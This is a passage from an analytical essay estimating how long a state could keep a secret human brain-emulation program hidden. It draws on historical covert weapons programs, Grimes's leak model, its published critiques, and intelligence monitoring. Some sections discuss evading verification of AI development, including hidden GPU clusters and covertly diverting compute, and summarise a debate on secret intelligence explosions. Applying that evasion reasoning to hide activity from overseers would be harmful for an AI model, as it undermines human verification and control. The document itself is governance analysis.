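Their advice on openness follows from the same condition. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, they think openness would make the technology safer. If computers are unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous. They lean toward the first possibility, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software. Openness can help because outsiders can find flaws in published software, and a government is less likely to panic about a rival's progress if it can read the rival's papers. But if anyone can hijack a data center, published emulation software gives the hijacker something very valuable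 to run on it.

The earlier computing estimates suggest that mass theft would not be the first danger. One human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips, so a thief would have to take over a data center to run a single copy. Even at the low end, a thousand copies would need about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026. Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Secrecy could cancel some of that benefit, because a state could hide a working emulation for ten years while chips became cheaper, then reveal it when it could run thousands of copies.

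In the early years a rival would gain more by stealing the emulation itself, and it could do so without first discovering the program. Intelligence services break into the networks of universities and hospitals, copy what they can and sort through it later. A service looking for vaccine research might find brain models instead. The full running model could take almost a year to copy over a one-gigabit connection, and someone would probably notice the traffic, but the functional model might take less than a second.

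Hiding inside open research would leave the program seriously exposed to theft. The published work would give a rival most of the methods, and the secret part might include a file small enough to email. An isolated program could keep its computers off outside networks, but that would be much harder for an institute that shares data with foreign partners every week. Its security staff would have to keep the secret and published work apart without telling most of their colleagues why. If they failed and a rival stole the file, the government might still believe its cover had worked, because the buildings, staff and public story would be unchanged.

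Bostrom thinks that openness about goals and safety measures in AI development is plausibly good, but that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make a race closer, leaving developers less willing to accept delays for safety. A state hiding an emulation program behind an open institute would share its methods while concealing its goal, which would help its rivals catch up but give them no chance to supervise its work. Sharing methods would probably help rivals less in emulation than in AI, since a rival that had read every paper would still need thousands of microscopes, or a stolen scan, to copy a human brain.

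## How long could the secret last?

A secret emulation program would probably stay hidden for two years, but probably not for twenty. If the chance of exposure were 10% each year, the program would have an 81% chance of staying secret for two years and a 12% chance for twenty. The historical record supports yearly rates from about 3% to 17%. Forecasts of how long the work would take also differ by decades.

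### How long the work would take

The state would need to keep the secret until the emulation worked and had been put to use. Before then, a rival that found out could copy the program, sabotage it or denounce it. Afterward the state might choose to reveal the program, though that would help rivals. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the Soviets used Smyth's official account of the atomic bomb project as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of newly drafted engineers.

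Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If they succeed, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until the end of the century. A program that started now and kept to his main forecast would take a little over twenty years.

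He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine measurements from many brains. A generic emulation would not have any particular person's memories or personality. It might be enough for studying disease, but a state that wanted copies of one brilliant physicist would need a further advance, and would have to keep the program secret for longer.

The work could go much faster if AI systems did nearly all of the research. The remaining steps would be physical, and most would have to happen in order. Technicians would measure how neurons change as they learn, test the whole method on mice, and only then preserve and scan a human brain. Neurons grown in a dish take months to mature. If everything worked the first time, six months might be enough, but it would more likely take over a year.

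Hurrying would also make the program bigger. The light-microscope scan described earlier needs about 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing it in one year would take 16,000 microscopes, costing $2.8 billion to $4 billion. Even with robots handling much of the tissue, the program might need 4,000 people. Someone would have to build the microscopes first, so two years is a more realistic minimum. A state with AI that good might also want emulation less, since the AI could do much of the work the state had wanted emulated people to do.

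### What a yearly risk adds up to

Suppose a program has the same chance, h, of being exposed each year. Its chance of staying secret for T years is then (1 − h)^T. If h is 10%, its chance of staying secret for two years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Secret after 2 years | Secret after 10 years | Secret after 20 years | Time until half of such programs are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
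| 3% | 94% | 74% | 54% | 23 years |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 14 years |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 12% | 7 years |
| 17% | 69% | 16% | 2% | 4 years |

The eight covert weapons programs compared earlier give a first estimate of h. They lasted about 9, 3, 8, 2, 3, 6, 1 and 16 years from their approximate starting dates until a foreign government or the public learned what they were for. That makes eight exposures in 48 years of secret work, or 17% a year. Intelligence services knew about some of the programs before the dates used here, and using those earlier dates would raise the rate. With only eight cases, a true rate anywhere from 7% to 30% could have produced this result by chance.

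All eight programs came to light, so the estimate leaves out any that never did. Suppose other programs each ran for ten years and nobody found them. One such program would lower the rate to 14%, eight to 6%, and 24 to 3%. We should expect roughly those numbers of unknown programs if the world eventually learns about 90%, 50% or 25% of all such programs, respectively.

Nuclear history partly supports the higher rates. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the IAEA's older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, but in every such case the weapons program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. The systems that verify the main American and Russian arms treaties have had no known major failures. An emulation program would face no inspectors, so its risk of discovery is probably lower than these records suggest.

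A single average rate can also mislead. Suppose a program is equally likely to be easy to find, with a 17% chance of discovery each year, or hard to find, with a 3% chance. The average is 10%, but the program has a 28% chance of staying secret for twenty years, more than twice what a constant 10% rate would give, because hard-to-find programs survive much more often. If it had already lasted ten years, there would be an 83% chance that it was hard to find. The government could then reasonably feel more confident, unless a rival had found the program and kept quiet.

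### Counting the people who could talk

Another approach starts with the number of people who know. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that each of N people has a small chance p of giving the secret away in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to end it. The chance of exposure within t years is then

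L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody leaks in a given year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that somebody does. The exponential adds up that risk over t years.

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one insider exposes the secret in a given year, from three scandals. For each, he used a high estimate of the number of people who knew and assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least one half by the time of exposure.

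| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Bad forensic science at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

A staff of 4,000 would fit a hurried scan, or a program with 2,000 posts and high turnover. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is 1.6%. Over ten years, the chance of exposure is 15% at that rate and 99.8% at his highest.

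Grimes was arguing that large conspiracies fail, so he used the lowest rate to give the conspiracy theorists every advantage. That was sensible for his purpose, but it makes 15% close to a best case for predicting whether a real program would stay secret.

At the low rate, the risk depends almost entirely on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 2,000 people working for twenty years have the same 15% chance of exposure as 4,000 working for ten. Finishing the scan sooner wouldn't much reduce the risk from the scanning staff, because the scan takes the same number of microscope-years however many microscopes are used. But it would reduce the number of years in which everyone else, such as the people building the functional model, could expose the program.

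Three days after the paper came out, a reader, nmrqip, pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that some of its curves were impossible. For secrets whose keepers gradually die, the total chance of exposure rose and then fell, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. That March, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the faulty equations with ones that add up the risk year by year. The results for a constant number of people, including the formula above, did not change. His follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected form.

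The formula also uses a yearly probability where it should use a rate, so it can never give more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know. For 4,000 people at the low rate, this error is negligible.

The data are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the headcounts are guesswork. Grimes counted the entire NSA workforce for PRISM, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people were involved. If 300 knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, about 409 per million. A team of 150 who understood an emulation program's aim would then have a 45% chance of exposing it within ten years. Applying Grimes's original rate to those 150 people would give 0.6%, which is far too low because that rate was calculated from the whole workforce, not just the people who knew the secret.

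The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and that his three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals. Another philosopher, M Dentith, objects that the people who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported fraud by others in his laboratory. Hagen replies that such people were still insiders at the institutions concerned. If so, honest neuroscientists at an emulation program's cover institute would also be a risk, and a count of the people who know the program's aim would leave them out.

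Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that this kind of argument can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to add members. But an emulation program would have to keep recruiting as it moved from mice to people.

Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders, and his model also doesn't account for spies. A spy like Klaus Fuchs could work in a program for years, and the program would still appear secret in data like Grimes's. Combining the 15% chance of a leak with the one in five chance, estimated earlier, that a team of 150 includes a spy gives about a 66% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, equivalent to an exposure rate of 4% a year. Purchases, satellites and hackers would raise that rate, so 4% looks like a reasonable minimum for a full-sized program.

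People might also not believe a leak. Hagen lists confessions about the Kennedy assassination that persuaded few people. A technician who claimed that her government had copied a human brain would sound like a crank, particularly after a company had announced that it had uploaded a fly. A foreign intelligence service would probably take her more seriously than newspapers would, especially if she brought documents.

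### Is anyone looking?

Governments have paid much more attention to AI since 2014, when Bostrom doubted that intelligence agencies were looking for promising projects. USCC's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The chapter also warns that Chinese genomics and biotech companies have gained access to key American technologies and data.

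Outside analysts also read the purchase requests that foreign militaries publish. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes Chinese military requests for facial and gait recognition, deepfake tools and technology for "cognitive domain" operations, meaning efforts to influence what people think. None of these requests involves mapping brains, but they are explicit, and similar requests for synapse-scale microscopes would give analysts a good lead.

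Private groups can do some of this work without spies. *Signals in the Noise*, a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, describes a two-year pilot project that used public data and machine learning to look for nuclear smuggling. Smugglers use front companies and forged documents, but they still leave records in trade, finance and shipping. Nobody appears to have built anything similar for brain research.

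The best evidence of official interest in brain mapping is still American intelligence funding for MICrONS, which must have taught officials a lot about what mapping requires. That funding doesn't show that anyone is tracking foreign laboratories for signs of emulation. There is little public evidence of such tracking, though agencies would not advertise it.

A search for a secret program would be easy to start, because so few people work on emulation. In a passage Carrigan quotes, Bostrom writes that it would not be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in artificial general intelligence. A list of emulation researchers would be much shorter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives its highest feasibility rating to the use of spies, whistleblowers and interviews, with a setup time of less than a year.

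Someone might also find the program by accident while searching for hidden AI projects. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, tracing the owners of known chips would probably leave around a million unaccounted for, which limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Outsiders still couldn't entirely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 chips, about the minimum for a human emulation. An agency that found such a site would probably suspect a secret AI project, and might learn its real purpose only after recruiting someone inside.

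Outside attention to brain emulation would probably grow while a slow program was running. If Schons is right, researchers working openly will have emulated a fly and perhaps a mouse by the 2030s, well before anyone scans a whole human brain. Those results would persuade other governments that human emulation was possible, just as a twenty-year program reached its most visible stage.

### Arguments about secret AI projects

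The fullest debate about keeping a modern technical project secret is about AI. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* asks whether a company could secretly use AI to speed up its own AI research until it had superhuman systems. It lists five objections: the company might need customers to train its models, it would need investors, foreign intelligence would probably find out anyway, employees would leak, and the computing and electricity would be hard to hide. It concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

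A state emulation program would avoid several of these problems. It would have no customers, and the government could fund it without investors. Its computers would also use far less power than an AI company's. The main remaining risks would be foreign intelligence and leaks by staff, which also account for most of the exposures in the historical cases.

The post's main reply to the worry about leaks is that AI would replace most human workers. AI systems can't leave the building, and managers can record everything the systems do and erase their memories. A few scientists could then direct thousands of these systems. In an emulation program, though, AI would replace the programmers long before it replaced the people who handled the tissue.

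Vetting would be slow as well. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project and says a standard American government background check can take months or years. In a program meant to finish in two years, checking 4,000 people could take as long as the scan. Skipping the checks would raise the risk of hiring a spy.

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, reports in *Additional research for Plan A* that many members of its team had different intuitions about covert AI projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain. The comments on the post quote its estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before an international deal on AI, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Even 0.1% of the January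 2026 stock would be about 15,000 chips, enough for a human emulation by the smaller estimates of the computing it needs.

### Slow and fast programs compared

The table below combines these risks for seven versions of the program. A slow program spends ten years on animals and ten on scanning and testing a human brain. A fast one uses AI for most of the research and takes two years. The yearly rates are judgments guided by the 3% to 17% range and raised for electron microscopes, which no historical case resembles.

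| Program | Cover | Yearly chance of exposure | Chance the secret lasts to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, light microscopes | Open brain institute | 3%, then 10% during the human scan | 26% |
| Slow, light microscopes | None, sealed laboratory | 6%, then 10% | 19% |
| Slow, electron microscopes | Open brain institute | 5%, then 30% | 2% |
| Slow, electron microscopes | None, sealed laboratory | 10%, then 30% | 1% |
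| Fast, light microscopes | Open brain institute | 15% | 72% |
| Fast, light microscopes | None, sealed laboratory | 20% | 64% |
| Fast, electron microscopes | Either | Not feasible | Not feasible |

A program to scan a brain in one year with electron microscopes would fail even if it didn't have to be secret, because it would need at least 190,000 of the machines, far more than the industry could supply. A slower program is barely more promising, because its orders would still stand out in the market.

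Cover matters less than speed in these estimates. It helps mainly in the first ten years of a slow program, before the human scan begins. A fast program would benefit somewhat from using an existing institute, which could order new microscopes without raising questions about the buyer.

The slow light-microscope estimates depend heavily on the yearly rate of exposure during the human scan. The program with an open institute would have a 44% chance of lasting to the end if that rate were 5% instead of 10%, and an 11% chance if it were 17%. There isn't enough evidence to tell which rate is right, because nobody has ever run a ten-year secret project of this kind, with modest buildings and a staff who could see that they were mapping a person.

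Even if foreign spies discovered a fast program, their government might have little time to respond. Governments that knew about Fordow, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, said nothing in public for years. If a rival discovered a two-year emulation program halfway through, the program could finish while officials were still debating whether its microscopes were for dementia research.
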